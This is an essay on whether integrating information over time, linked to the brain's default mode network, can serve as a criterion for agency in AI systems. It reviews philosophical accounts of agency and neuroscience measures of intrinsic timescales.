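# Temporal Integration of Information as a Criterion for Agency in Artificial Systems

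## What is being claimed about time, information and agency

Agency is the capacity of a system to act on its surroundings in pursuit of goals. Philosophers, biologists and AI researchers disagree about what else it requires. One view is that a system is an agent in the full sense only if it combines information that arrives at different moments, over long stretches of time, so that earlier and later information jointly shape what it does now. Combining information in this way is usually called temporal integration. Some who find the idea attractive point to the default mode network (DMN), a group of connected brain regions, mainly along the midline, that are more active at rest than during most tasks directed at the outside world. If the DMN integrates information over time in humans, perhaps one can look for the same process in a machine.

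A thermostat turns the heating on or off by comparing the present temperature with a set point, and yesterday's reading has no effect on what it does. A person who promised last month to help a friend move house, and who turns up on Saturday although nothing around them that day prompts them to, acts on information they received weeks ago. This use of older information may seem to be what makes the person an agent and the thermostat a mere device.

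It may not be the only difference, though. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026), a theory of agency in living things, compares the thermostat with a flame, a hurricane and a cell. All of them can show stable or recurrent behaviour, but the norms behind that stability have different origins, and a thermostat's come from its user. A thermostat that logged its readings for a year and averaged them would still maintain a temperature that somebody else chose.

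The question matters in practice because companies now sell software as "agents". *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) reports on a symposium of philosophers and AI researchers. The philosopher Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre warned there that the label can confuse people about responsibility, trust and moral standing. Responsibility for a harmful act depends partly on whether the system that caused it was an agent or a tool. Jeff Sebo, at the same symposium, tied questions of moral status and responsibility to richer forms of agency that involve beliefs, intentions and reflection.

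### The default mode network

In early brain imaging studies, researchers scanned people during a task and during a control condition, such as lying still or looking passively at a picture, and subtracted the control scan from the task scan. They were looking for increases in brain activity, which they found in areas that varied with the task, but they also kept finding decreases in much the same areas whatever the task. Raichle, MacLeod and colleagues (2001), in *A default mode of brain function*, started from a pooled analysis of nine such studies, with 132 participants, that showed these consistent decreases.

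A decrease of this kind is ambiguous. People in the control condition are awake and presumably thinking about something, so daydreaming might have activated these areas, and the "decrease" would then just be the end of the daydream. To check, Raichle and colleagues measured the fraction of the oxygen reaching each area that the area extracts. When a brain area becomes more active, its blood supply rises by more than its oxygen use, so this fraction falls. An area activated at rest should therefore extract a smaller fraction than the brain as a whole. In two groups of 19 adults, resting with their eyes closed, none of the areas in question differed significantly from the average. A further 11 people showed no significant change in blood flow to these areas when they opened their eyes and looked at a cross on a screen. The team concluded that the areas have a baseline of continuous activity,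 a "default mode", and drop below it when a task demands attention.

"Active at rest" therefore means steadily at work, not specially aroused. It also doesn't mean that every part of the network uses more energy than its neighbours. In the 2001 measurements, two midline areas had blood flow and oxygen use above the brain's average in both groups, and two areas on the left side were below it. Quanta Magazine's *What Your Brain Is Doing When You're Not Doing Anything* (2024) gives a simpler popular account, in which the areas use more energy at rest than the rest of the brain.

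Soon after, *Functional connectivity in the resting brain* (Greicius, Krasnow and colleagues, 2002) found that the listed areas form a network, with activity that rises and falls together while a person rests. The main members are the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead; the posterior cingulate cortex and the neighbouring precuneus, on the midline towards the back; and part of the parietal lobe on each side. Many descriptions add the hippocampus, which is important for memory. *The default mode network in cognition*, a review of the network's layout, stresses that these regions lie far from the parts of the cortex that receive sights and sounds. They sit at the far ends of processing streams that begin there, which may be why their activity often seems to have little to do with what a person is seeing.

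Researchers have not settled what the default mode network is for. They have linked it to mind wandering, remembering one's past, picturing one's future, working out what other people think, and understanding language. Menon (2023), in *20 years of the default mode network*, proposes that in all of these the network combines memory, language and knowledge of meanings. He has suggested that the result is a running story about oneself. Lucina Uddin, a neuroscientist who also studies the network, told Quanta Magazine that it is "kind of silly" to expect one network to do one thing.

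Tying the DMN to agency is awkward because Raichle and colleagues identified its regions by their reduced activity during goal-directed behaviour, when one would expect an organ of agency to be most active. One reply is that much of the work of acting well happens beforehand. *Dark control* (Dohmatob, Dumas and Bzdok, 2020) describes the DMN in terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards. In this model an agent has a policy, which says what to do in each situation, and a value function, which says how much reward to expect from it. During idle moments the network replays remembered episodes or makes up new ones, works out how they would have ended, and corrects the values and the policy, so that the improved policy is ready when a real situation arises. Mind wandering and even dreams would then be a kind of practice. The model is a proposed interpretation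 of existing findings, and *Dark control* explicitly does not claim that the DMN is identical with such an algorithm. But some of the findings it collects are causal. Direct stimulation of neurons in a monkey's posterior midline cortex, part of the network, made the animal try options it would otherwise have avoided.

A newer result complicates the idea that the DMN quietens during tasks. In the preprint *Task-evoked deactivations*, Blazey, Lee and colleagues (2026) scanned 22 healthy older adults using two methods at once, the usual fMRI signal (which depends on blood oxygen) and a tracer that shows how much glucose each region consumes. The participants rested, pressed a button whenever a checkerboard appeared, or silently completed words from their first three letters. During the tasks, the fMRI signal in the DMN fell, as expected, but glucose use did not fall and typically rose. A drop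 in the fMRI signal therefore can't be taken to mean that the network has become inactive, although the rise in glucose use doesn't show what the extra glucose is used for.

### Four meanings of temporal integration

Much of the difficulty in this subject comes from the phrase "integrating information over time", which covers at least four different things.

One of them is slow ongoing activity. When someone lies in a scanner with nothing to do, the signal from one brain region drifts slowly, so its current level is a good guide to its level a few seconds later, while the signal from another region jitters and soon bears no relation to its own past. A region's intrinsic timescale is how long this resemblance lasts. Golesorkhi (2021), a dissertation on these timescales, treats them as a feature that the brain has prior to any particular mental task, and mentions possible uses in AI design.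 The measurement doesn't require the region to be combining anything, since the temperature of a large tank of water also drifts slowly and can be predicted well from its recent past.

Another is a long integration window for input. A listener who hears "and then she opened the letter" will understand it differently depending on who "she" is and what the letter is likely to contain, and the story may have supplied both a minute earlier. Researchers can measure this window by keeping the present input fixed, changing something earlier, and seeing whether the response to the present input changes. The window reaches back as far as such changes still affect the response, which is typically seconds to minutes in brain studies. Yeshurun, Nguyen and Hasson (2021), in *The default mode network*, base their account of the DMN on studies of this kind using stories and films. They call it a "sense-making"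 network that combines incoming information with what a person already knows as a situation unfolds.

Mental time travel is a separate concept, which means recalling episodes from one's own past and imagining episodes in one's own future. A person may take only a few seconds to remember a visit to the dentist ten years ago. We can therefore learn almost nothing about the period over which the brain combined signals to produce a thought from the period the thought is about.

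Plans can also bind action over days or years. A student decides in January to spend the autumn abroad, and because of that decision she turns down a flat in May and takes a language course in June. The plan rules out some options and sets smaller tasks. She need not keep it in mind all the time, and for most of the spring she surely doesn't, but she must recall it when it is relevant. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theory of delegated AI systems, makes this point about an older tradition of programs built around beliefs, desires and intentions. It argues that giving a program a commitment is not enough, because something must also determine when the commitment affects its behaviour.

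A system can have some of these four without the others, so evidence for one is not evidence for another. The water tank has slow activity but no plans. A calendar program can issue a reminder five years after somebody typed it in, which is a long reach, without slow activity or anything that resembles remembering an episode. A program could take account of every page of a long novel when it answers a question about the last page, and then carry nothing over to its next task.

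In humans they are harder to separate, because the DMN appears in research on several of them. It has slow resting activity, responds to the thread of a story, and is active when people imagine their future. These findings may all reflect one capacity, but Dohmatob and colleagues note in passing that activity that overlaps in location need not reflect the same computation. It would take a separate experiment to show that a region's slow drift enables people to follow a story, let alone keep a promise.

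### The argument, reconstructed

Put together, the claims about time, the brain and machines make an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Full agency requires temporal integration over extended periods.
2. In humans, the DMN contributes to that integration.
3. What counts for agency is the function that the DMN performs, and not the tissue that performs it.
4. Therefore one can test an artificial system for this requirement of agency by finding out whether it integrates information over extended periods.

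This is a reconstruction from the work of different authors, who did not write its parts to fit together and might well object to the whole.

Premises like the opening one are common. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency*, an essay on what AI might learn from animals, defines agency as the ability to pursue goals autonomously "over extended periods", and its examples include mice and even worms. The phrase is loose, since it has to cover the short time a worm spends following a chemical trail. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025), a framework for judging whether an AI system keeps a stable identity, is stricter. It makes continuity over time a "minimal prerequisite for reliable agency", where continuity means lasting memory of what matters to the system's identity, stable goals, corrections that stick, and a consistent voice and role.

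The mathematician David Mumford comes closest to making the whole argument in *AIs and Humans with Agency* (2026). He notes that children begin to form episodic memories and anticipate future events at around four or five, and that mature planning arrives in adolescence. The long-range connections that the default mode network (DMN) depends on reach key stages at about the same ages. Mumford also adopts the vision pioneer David Marr's idea that brains and machines face the same problems, so a single theory of the computation can cover both, whether it is carried out in silicon or brain tissue. He proposes an AI design in which a central language model feeds several acting modules through links modelled on the DMN's pathways.

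The matching ages are weak evidence for the DMN's role, because many long-range connections mature over the same years, as does nearly everything else about a child. Mumford is mainly concerned that machines lack social understanding. He offers his links as a way to build an agent and states no test of temporal integration. Work that hardly depends on the DMN does offer tests. For example, *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) sets out criteria for agents built on language models. One criterion is "temporal continuity", the capacity to maintain a coherent picture of people, things and states over a long interaction. A system's later assertions should be consistent with its earlier ones unless new information has changed the matter, and it should detect when new information contradicts them.

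The existence of such criteria suggests that, oddly, the argument's conclusion doesn't depend on its premise about the brain. If full agency requires temporal integration, and if only function counts, then one may test machines for temporal integration whether or not the DMN has anything to do with it. The premise about the DMN could still help by showing what the required integration looks like in the one sort of system that everybody accepts as a full agent, how long "extended" is, and perhaps what to measure. A large part of the question about the brain evidence is whether neuroscience can provide these details.

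The other weak point is that the premises share a phrase but may use it in different senses. The opening premise is most plausible as a claim about plans, since a creature that could never act today on what it settled last week would lack something we expect of a full agent. The premise about the DMN has the most direct measurements behind it when read as a claim about slow activity and integration windows of seconds to minutes. On those readings the premises are about different things, and the conclusion doesn't follow. To repair the argument, one would have to show either that agency also requires the short-range kinds of integration, or that the DMN's short-range integration is part of how people carry out long-range plans. Both are possible, but using the word "integration" in both premises doesn't establish either.

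The premise that only function counts is also a substantial commitment. It turns a fact about brains into a criterion based on what a system's processes do, regardless of what the system is made of. Participants at the symposium that Facal reports disagreed about this premise, and some held that agency depends on a living body that has to maintain itself.

### Necessary, sufficient and graded criteria

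Suppose that a good measure of temporal integration were to hand. What a result would mean depends on which kind of criterion it serves.

A system that fails a necessary condition for agency is not an agent, but a system that meets it may or may not be one. The argument above supports only a test of this kind, because its opening premise covers only what agency requires. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) likewise claims only a necessary condition in its title. It uses thermostats and memristors as examples. Memristors are circuit elements whose resistance depends on the current that has already passed through them.

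If a condition is sufficient for agency, anything that meets it is an agent, though some agents may not meet it. Temporal integration is a poor candidate for such a condition. A memristor is built so that its response to the present depends on its past, but few people would call it an agent for that reason. López-Díaz and Gershenson hold that agency is closely tied to processes unfolding at different speeds, but they reject mere persistence as a sufficient condition because too many things would then count as agents.

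A graded indicator provides evidence for or against agency but doesn't settle the question alone. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) uses indicators this way, though to assess consciousness rather than agency. Its many questions include whether a system can complete tasks with a significant number of sequential steps and whether it can recall what happened, where and when.

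Necessary conditions, sufficient conditions and useful indicators can be distinguished by two probabilities: P(pass | agent), the chance that an agent passes the test, and P(pass | non-agent), the chance that a non-agent does. The first is 1 for a necessary condition, and the second is 0 for a sufficient one. For a useful indicator, the first only has to be higher than the second, and the ratio between them measures how strongly a pass supports agency. If all agents and nine in ten non-agents pass a test, a pass raises the probability that a system is an agent from 50 to about 53 percent. If only one in ten non-agents pass, the probability rises to about 91 percent. In both cases, failing the test lowers it to zero. Meeting a necessary condition can therefore be almost no evidence of agency, which is a concern for temporal integration if ordinary software can meet the criterion by saving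 notes to a file.

"Graded" can mean that the evidence for agency comes in degrees, as in that example, or that agency itself does, and people often confuse the two. At the symposium, Clémence Bergerot, Tegan Maharaj and Dominic Martin each defended the second view, and Maharaj named long-term planning among the features by which one could measure how agentic a system is. If they are right, a longer reach in time might make a system more of an agent, with no threshold it has to cross. Someone who thinks agency is all-or-nothing can accept the same measurements but treat them only as grounds for more or less confidence that the system is an agent.

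Some papers use both necessary and sufficient conditions. *The Narrative Continuity Test* introduces continuity as a prerequisite for agency, which is a necessary condition. It then says that a system which satisfies all five of its dimensions together constitutes "a single temporal subject", which is a sufficient condition for something other than agency. By the framework's own wording, a system could satisfy every dimension and count as a single temporal subject, but whether it is an agent would remain open.

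## Philosophical accounts that make agency depend on time

Many philosophers connect agency with time, but in different ways. Some emphasize decisions that still govern what a person does a month later. Others emphasize a creature's awareness that it has a past and a future, the history that made it respond as it does, or its ability to look ahead before it acts. Philosophers who agree that one of these matters can still disagree about whether a system without it is a lesser agent or no agent at all.

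### Decisions that bind later action

In the philosopher Michael Bratman's well-known account of planning agency, people settle on plans in advance and later act on them. Because their time and knowledge are limited, they make partial plans and fill in the details as they go. *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman, 2017) describes how a plan settles a question, raises further questions about how to carry out the plan, rules out options that don't fit (as the student's autumn abroad ruled out the flat), and guides the action when the time comes.

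Plans also refer to one another. Packing today makes sense because of the ticket bought last week and the flight tomorrow. Bratman thinks such links help make someone the same person over time. This idea draws on the tradition of John Locke, which explains personal identity by psychological continuity.

Bratman takes one of his examples from Jean-Paul Sartre. A young man must choose between staying with his mother and leaving to fight with the Free French, and he has no common measure for the two. He decides to stay. Later he reconsiders, still unable to compare them, and decides to fight. Each decision expresses something he values, so he governs himself at both moments. But switching breaks the continuity between the decisions, and Bratman concludes that the young man's self-governance over time is weaker than if he had kept to his first decision.

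One argument for keeping to the intention is that settling questions is what intentions are for, but Bratman finds this inconclusive. A critic could reply that an intention settles a question only as long as the person believes that the reasons strongly favour it, which the young man never believed. Bratman turns instead to a comparison with people who act together. Two people who paint a house together each intend to do it partly through the other's intention, and they keep their plans compatible. A candidate who decides in the afternoon how she will answer a question at an evening interview relates to herself in a similar way. In the afternoon she counts on her intention lasting until the evening, and in the evening she fills in the details to fit what she worked out earlier. Bratman admits that the comparison is only partial, because her evening self can't affect what she did in the afternoon.

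The comparison may explain why people value this sort of continuity, but it gives no reason to deny that the young man is an agent, and Bratman doesn't deny it. In his earlier *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), he wrote that adult humans are purposive agents but "more than that", because they also reflect on their motives, make plans and see themselves as lasting through time. So Bratman, the philosopher most closely associated with planning agency, treats it as a richer form of agency within a larger class.

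Of the four senses of temporal integration, Bratman's account requires the one in which plans bind action. The candidate's intention has to last from afternoon to evening, but it could do so as a stored memory, without slow brain activity or a long window over incoming signals. Bratman bases his argument on what intentions do and how people act together, and it doesn't involve the DMN.

*Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026), a conference abstract, disputes the order of events in Bratman's account. On its reading of Bratman, forming an intention comes before planning and ends deliberation, and the person then moves from reasoning about ends to reasoning about means. The abstract argues that reinforcement learning casts doubt on both claims. A reinforcement learner tries things, observes what happens and compares it with what it expected. The past could therefore guide later conduct without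 any point at which deliberation ended. If people often work this way, a test that looked for a recorded decision and later adherence to it would miss much of how their past guides their actions.

### Awareness of oneself in time

Danielle Swanepoel's "Common Ground Agency" requires more than plans. In *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, Swanepoel and Corks (2024) summarise its four minimal criteria as deliberative self-reflection, awareness of oneself in time, critical awareness of one's environment, and norm violation. Swanepoel concluded that AI falls short on at least two of these, including norm violation.

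Swanepoel's agent must have some grasp that it existed before and will exist later. Storing a plan and following it next week is not enough, because a program could do that without representing itself as the thing that made the plan. Among the four senses, this requirement is closest to mental time travel, although it seems to require less. A woman can know that she was once a child and will one day be old without reliving or picturing any episode. Stated this way, the criterion also sets no length of time and does not refer to the DMN.

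In *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, Rousse similarly requires a subject with reflective self-consciousness to form commitments about how things are, hold them over time and revise them in light of reasons. But Rousse offers this as an account of self-consciousness, and the question in dispute is whether every agent needs self-consciousness.

Swanepoel and Corks add another feature to the list, the ability to break a tie by creating a reason. They take the idea from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who imagines someone with equally good reasons to become a philosopher or a trapeze artist. She could toss a coin, or she could, by an act of will, make her secret love of sequins her reason for choosing the trapeze. Swanepoel and Corks argue that current AI systems break ties only by mechanisms their designers built in. For instance, when several neural networks vote on whether a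 tumour is benign, designers use an odd number of networks to prevent a tie.

The proposal does not explicitly involve time, but it seems to need something that lasts. Sartre's young man also faces a choice that his reasons don't settle. If he wills a reason to stay on Monday, that act alone doesn't prevent him from willing a reason to leave on Tuesday. He has made a commitment only if the reason he created on Monday still constrains him on Tuesday, so the proposal seems to need something like Bratman's plans.

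### A history that shapes present action

Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, start from biology. They defend the idea that a whole organism can cause things to happen, and that the cause is not really some circuit inside it or some stimulus outside it. They propose eight criteria:

- thermodynamic autonomy, which involves a physical boundary that keeps the system out of equilibrium with its surroundings;
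- persistence;
- endogenous activity, meaning activity that the system generates itself;
- holistic integration;
- indeterminacy at the lowest physical level;
- multiple realisability, meaning that many different physical arrangements can produce the same higher-level pattern;
- historicity;
- norms that apply to the agent as a whole.

Potter and Mitchell regard each criterion as necessary, but also as a matter of degree.

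An agent must persist long enough to act. An organism persists by constantly rebuilding itself, keeping its pattern while its atoms change, whereas a rock persists because it is hard. Potter and Mitchell call the question of how long an agent must last "open (and probably unproductive)", and they do not specify what "extended periods" means.

The criterion of endogenous activity comes closest to research on the default mode network (DMN). Examples in the account include nerve circuits that spontaneously produce the rhythms of walking and swimming. The account also cites a later paper by Raichle to show that the brain uses almost as much energy at rest as during a demanding task, but this concerns the whole brain, and the account doesn't mention the DMN. Endogenous activity must come from within, but it doesn't have to be slow.

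Holistic integration is mostly about how an organism's parts work together and only incidentally about time. Biologists can trace a pathway in a bacterium from a receptor that detects food to the flagellum that drives it along. Potter and Mitchell argue that no part can be singled out as the cause of the swimming, because the cell's metabolic state constantly alters how the pathway works. They also say that the bacterium's steering "relies on temporal integration", because it responds to changes in concentration as it moves and not to the absolute level. It must therefore retain some trace of the concentration it met a moment ago. This is an integration window in the ordinary sense, although a very short one, in an organism without neurons. If bacteria integrate information over time, the claim that full agency requires integration over extended periods depends heavily on the word "extended".

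Historicity concerns a much longer past. According to Potter and Mitchell, a bacterium is built to approach a food molecule because its ancestors did well by doing so, and this history gives the molecule its meaning for the bacterium. In animals with nervous systems, what the individual has learned adds to what it inherited. The history may cover millions of generations, but the bacterium isn't combining information from those generations now. It is using a mechanism that evolved over them, so historicity fits none of the four senses. A trained neural network also carries its past in its structure. However, Potter and Mitchell tie meaning to a process that selects for persistence, while the basic training of a language model rewards correct prediction of text.

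van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, insist on a history that belongs to the individual. Theirs is a threshold model, which sorts systems into agents and non-agents. Three things always influence what an agent does and which goals it forms: its accessible history (what this individual has learned and achieved), its adaptive repertoire (the ways in which it can interact with its surroundings, which it can extend), and the environment. The agent's actions and goals in turn change how these three influence it. Single-celled organisms fall below the threshold, because their reaction to light, for example, seems to depend on their kind and not on anything that has happened to them individually. An agent can also develop goals that nobody gave it. A capuchin monkey learns from other monkeys to crack open food with a stone, and may then set about cracking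 open every object it finds.

Two AI systems from 2023 illustrate the threshold. Coscientist used the language model GPT-4 to design and run chemistry experiments, with tools for searching the web, reading documentation, running code and directing laboratory equipment. Its working information returned to its initial state after each experiment, so van Lier and Muñoz-Gil conclude that it lacked an accessible history. Its set of tools was also fixed. Joon Sung Park and colleagues built a simulated town in which a language model controlled the characters. The software stored each character's experiences in a "memory stream" and retrieved relevant ones before the character acted. The characters also occasionally summarised their recent behaviour. One character, prompted to hold a Valentine's party, invited nine others, and those who accepted changed their plans for the day. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil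 think these characters were arguably genuine agents within the simulation, though Park and colleagues made no such claim and reported that the characters sometimes retrieved the wrong memory or embellished what they knew.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's model requires temporal integration in the sense of a long integration window, because past events must affect the present response. Text stored in a file can meet this requirement, so the model excludes ordinary software mainly by requiring that the past also shape new goals. Kagan and colleagues approach dependence on the past formally, in their information-processing hierarchy, but van Lier and Muñoz-Gil give no measure of it and no minimum length for the window. They don't mention the DMN, and they deliberately avoid making life or consciousness a condition for agency.

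The word "always" is also a problem, because a foal that stands up and looks for milk in its first hour has almost no history of its own. It seems odd to say that the foal isn't an agent yet when it is so plainly after something. Perhaps the ability to acquire a history is enough, but then it is harder to exclude Coscientist, which, as van Lier and Muñoz-Gil accept, could in principle have carried information from one task to the next.

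### Looking ahead before acting

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed a division based on the future instead of the past, between systems that model the consequences of actions they haven't taken yet and systems that don't. A system of the first kind has to represent the outcomes of different actions and choose between them. The further ahead its model reaches, the greater its temporal depth.

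Depth of this kind needs little memory. A program that plays Go can explore long sequences of moves from the current position with almost no record of how that position arose, so it looks far ahead without combining much information that arrived at different times. Friston's proposal is therefore closest to the forward-looking half of mental time travel, but it does not require the imagined future to be an episode in one's own life. One can state it without referring to the DMN, although Dohmatob and colleagues suggest a similar role for the network, which is to work out how made-up episodes would end.

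### Time as one dimension among several

The accounts so far make time part of a condition that an agent (or an agent of the richer sort) must meet. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung instead describes a system's agency by a profile with five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (the ability to affect the world without someone else's help), planning, and acting for reasons. The further ahead a system can plan, the higher it scores on planning. To score at all on this dimension, it must have learned that some outcomes are worth reaching because of what they make possible later. Dung thinks scrub jays and programs trained by reinforcement learning meet this requirement.

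But a system can be an agent without any ability to plan. The only dimension agency requires is minimal goal-directedness, which a system has if it aims for certain states in many different situations and maintains them despite disturbances. Dung thinks that all living things have it and that a pocket calculator doesn't.

Treating agency as a profile of several dimensions, as Dung does, also means that measuring planning alone can't show that one system is more of an agent overall than another. The first must score at least as high as the second on every dimension and higher on at least one. Suppose a program plans a year ahead but can do nothing until a person carries out its advice, while a simple robot plans only seconds ahead but acts on its own. Neither is more of an agent overall, because planning further ahead doesn't compensate for the program's dependence on people.

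Dung argues that if a chatbot can't carry knowledge from one conversation to another, its ability to plan over longer periods is severely constrained. This is a reasonable inference about projects that outlast a conversation, but it doesn't make retention a condition of agency. The constraint is one way short-range and long-range integration might depend on each other.

The working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025; updated July 2026) lists seven capacities that can each be more or less developed: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. Planning here means working out and carrying out sequences of actions across time. The paper includes episodic memory only among the additional capacities that more sophisticated agency requires, such as logical reasoning and communication.

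Chai and Railton give two examples of low-level agents, a sponge larva and a robot vacuum cleaner. The larva has only a precursor of a nervous system and can't plan, but it swims towards light, avoids immediate threats and finds a place to settle on a coral reef. The vacuum cleaner learns a map of the room by wandering about, and starts up from time to time to check the dust on the floor. Chai and Railton see little reason not to call either one an agent, as long as people keep its limitations in mind. Both use outside information and internal resources to get something done. A grain of sand carried by a current does not, even if it follows the same path as the larva.

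To build a map, the vacuum cleaner must combine what it detects in one corner with what it detected in another some minutes earlier. Its integration window is therefore fairly long, possibly longer than the larva's, but few people would rank it above the larva as an agent for that reason. For Dung, and for Chai and Railton, the sense of temporal integration that matters most is the one about plans, and it affects how developed an agent is. Neither the five dimensions nor the seven capacities are defined by brain regions. None of these philosophical accounts gives a reason to believe that the DMN has a special connection with agency, so any such reason will have to come from brain research.

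### An animal that pursues food and plans nothing

A hypothetical small marine worm follows a scent to its food. It turns when the scent weakens, backs away from harmful chemicals and stops when it has eaten. It decides nothing in advance and is not aware of itself as having a past or future.

Dung would call the worm an agent with a modest profile, as would Chai and Railton. Potter and Mitchell would presumably say that it meets their criteria to some degree, since even bacteria do well on several of them. *Naturalizing relevance realization* supports a similar conclusion. It grounds agency in the way living things maintain themselves, so an organism that keeps its own organisation going is already autonomous in a minimal sense and acts on its own behalf. The vacuum cleaner doesn't maintain itself, so it would not qualify. In Bratman's terms, the worm isn't a planning agent, but it could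 be a purposive one. Swanepoel's criteria exclude it. For Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, the answer depends on whether the worm learns. It falls below their threshold if everything it does follows from being that kind of worm, but it may pass if its own experience shapes what it does and which goals it forms.

The case for calling the worm an agent is strong. It pursues something, adjusts when circumstances change, and moves in ways one can explain and predict by supposing that it is seeking food. Chai and Railton add that the earliest agents already had to secure what they needed to survive and reproduce, and that creatures with more elaborate abilities evolved from them. If agency began only with long-range planning, one would need another word for what those earlier creatures were doing, and it would mean much the same as "agency".

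If the worm is an agent, then long temporal integration distinguishes one kind of agency but isn't necessary for agency in general. This doesn't refute the opening premise of the argument about the DMN, which concerns "full" agency, but it makes that premise a much weaker claim. A system that failed a test of temporal integration might still be an agent in the way the worm is, pursuing goals and causing side effects that affect people.

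One reply is to reserve the word "agent" for the richer kind. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier (2023) argued that AI researchers should adopt a narrower sense of the word, closer to the one used in philosophy of mind and action. She and Muñoz-Gil later gave a practical reason, which is that calling something an agent changes how people treat it, including which responsibilities they are willing to give it. People rely on machines without trusting them, and a system that has only some agent-like qualities still needs fail-safes. If the word also covers a sponge larva, it can't help people decide how to treat a system or what responsibilities to give it.

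This is a fair complaint about loose usage, but it doesn't establish where the line should go. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil reject Swanepoel's account of agency because, in their view, it excludes most animals, and their standard example of an agent is a cat. Yet people don't hold cats responsible for breaking mugs. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil argue that living with a cat that likes to push things off tables changes people's behaviour, because they learn not to leave mugs there. That is true, but people with robot vacuum cleaners also learn to pick up cables. The concern with trust and responsibility supports a category of beings that can understand why something is wrong, which is far narrower than the category of beings with a history of their own.

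Two terms from Pollock's *Planning Agents* would avoid much of this. Pollock calls anything that acts upon the world an agent, and reserves "rational agent" for those that do so intelligently, by making and carrying out plans. In these terms, the worm is an agent, the student with her plans for the autumn is a rational agent, and the premise becomes a claim about rational agency.

The disagreement is partly about words, but it is also about which abilities actually occur together, and conceptual analysis alone can't determine that. Chai and Railton hold that their seven capacities form a "functional kind", meaning that when they occur together they work together and let a system do things such as pursue a goal across changing circumstances. If long temporal integration regularly occurred with a group of other abilities, a line drawn there would mark a real division among systems, whatever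 the two sides were called. Dung, by contrast, maintains that once a system has minimal goal-directedness, the remaining dimensions are conceptually independent, so a high score on one doesn't guarantee any particular score on another. The abilities might also cluster in animals, which all have bodies to feed, but occur separately in language models. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) examines whether language models are agents.

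## Recordings of how long brain regions hold information

Neuroscientists have measured both slow ongoing activity and integration windows in the human brain, and they often treat slow activity as a sign that a region has a long window.

### From a recording to a number

A recording of a brain region is a list of numbers, one for each sample the scanner took. To find the region's autocorrelation window (ACW), a researcher copies the list, shifts the copy by one sample and computes its correlation with the original, then repeats this with shifts of two samples, three samples and so on. With no shift the correlation is 1, because the lists are identical. The correlation falls as the shift grows, quickly if the signal jitters and slowly if it drifts. ACW-50 is the time shift at which the correlation first drops to one half, and ACW-0 is the time shift at which it first reaches zero.

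Suppose each sample keeps a fraction f of the previous one and adds fresh random noise. The correlation after k samples is then f^k, which equals one half when k = ln(0.5)/ln(f). If the scanner takes one sample every 2 seconds and f is 0.5, the correlation falls to one half after one sample, so ACW-50 is 2 seconds. If f is 0.9, it takes about 6.6 samples, or 13 seconds.

ACW-0 is harder to interpret because it depends on the length of the recording and on how researchers filtered it, as well as on the brain. In this example the correlation never reaches zero, and with f at 0.9 it is still about 0.04 after a minute. In a real recording it does reach zero, partly because researchers usually subtract the recording's average from every sample, which forces the estimated correlation below zero at some delay.

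ACW can also refer to other calculations. Golesorkhi, Gomez-Pilar and colleagues (2021) note in *The brain and its time* that some fMRI studies use the area under the correlation curve up to the point where the curve reaches zero. In *Temporal integration as “common currency” of brain and self*, Kolvoort, Wainio-Theberge and colleagues (2020) introduce the ACW as the delay at which the correlation falls to one half, but they calculate the full width of the curve at half its height, which is twice that delay because it counts shifts in both directions.

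The power-law exponent (PLE) comes from the same recording by another route. Researchers compute the signal's power spectrum, which shows how strong its fluctuations are at each frequency. In the brain the slow ones are stronger, and the relation roughly follows

power ∝ 1 / frequency^β

where β is the PLE. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope −β, so one fits a line to the spectrum and reverses the sign of its slope. If β is 0, all frequencies are equally strong, as in white noise. If β is 1, fluctuations at 1 hertz have ten times the power of fluctuations at 10 hertz, and if β is 2, a hundred times. The 31 people in the study by Kolvoort and colleagues had an average PLE of 1.24, which makes the ratio about 17.

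Each brain rhythm adds a bump to the spectrum, which can tilt the fitted line. Kolvoort's team therefore also resampled the recordings by many different factors, which moves the bumps without changing the underlying slope. They then took the median of the resulting spectra, which removes most of the rhythms. This gave an average exponent of 1.05, over a narrower range of frequencies.

The ACW and the PLE are not strictly equivalent, although the team calls them mathematically equivalent. The theorem behind that claim allows one to calculate the complete power spectrum from the complete autocorrelation curve, but each measure keeps only one number from its curve. The signal in the worked example has a well-defined ACW but no single exponent, because its spectrum is flat at low frequencies and steep at higher ones. Kolvoort and colleagues report both measures because they accept that real recordings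 contain processes that don't follow a power law. The measures still overlap a good deal, so if both correlate with the same behaviour in the same recordings, that is closer to one finding than to two.

### The gradient from sensory regions to the DMN

The most detailed figures come from Golesorkhi, Gomez-Pilar and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal hierarchy of intrinsic neural timescales converges with spatial core-periphery organization*. They used recordings of 89 people made with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. The participants rested for about six minutes while looking at a red cross. They also did three tasks: listening to stories and doing arithmetic in the first, moving their hands and feet in the second, and holding pictures in mind in the third.

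The team divided the cortex into as many as 360 regions and calculated both ACWs for each. It then compared a "core" with a "periphery" made up mainly of networks for seeing, hearing, touch and movement. In the strictest version, the core consisted of the DMN and the frontoparietal and cingulo-opercular networks, which are involved in controlling attention and tasks.

Core regions had longer windows than peripheral ones. At rest, the difference in Cohen's d (the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the values) was between 0.66 and 0.77 for ACW-50 and between 0.78 and 1.63 for ACW-0, depending on how the team separated core from periphery. If the values are roughly bell-shaped, a core region picked at random has a longer window than a peripheral one about 69 percent of the time when d is 0.7, and about 87 percent of the time when d is 1.63. The difference remained after a correction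 for how far forward in the head each region lies, which matters because the speed of brain rhythms also changes from front to back.

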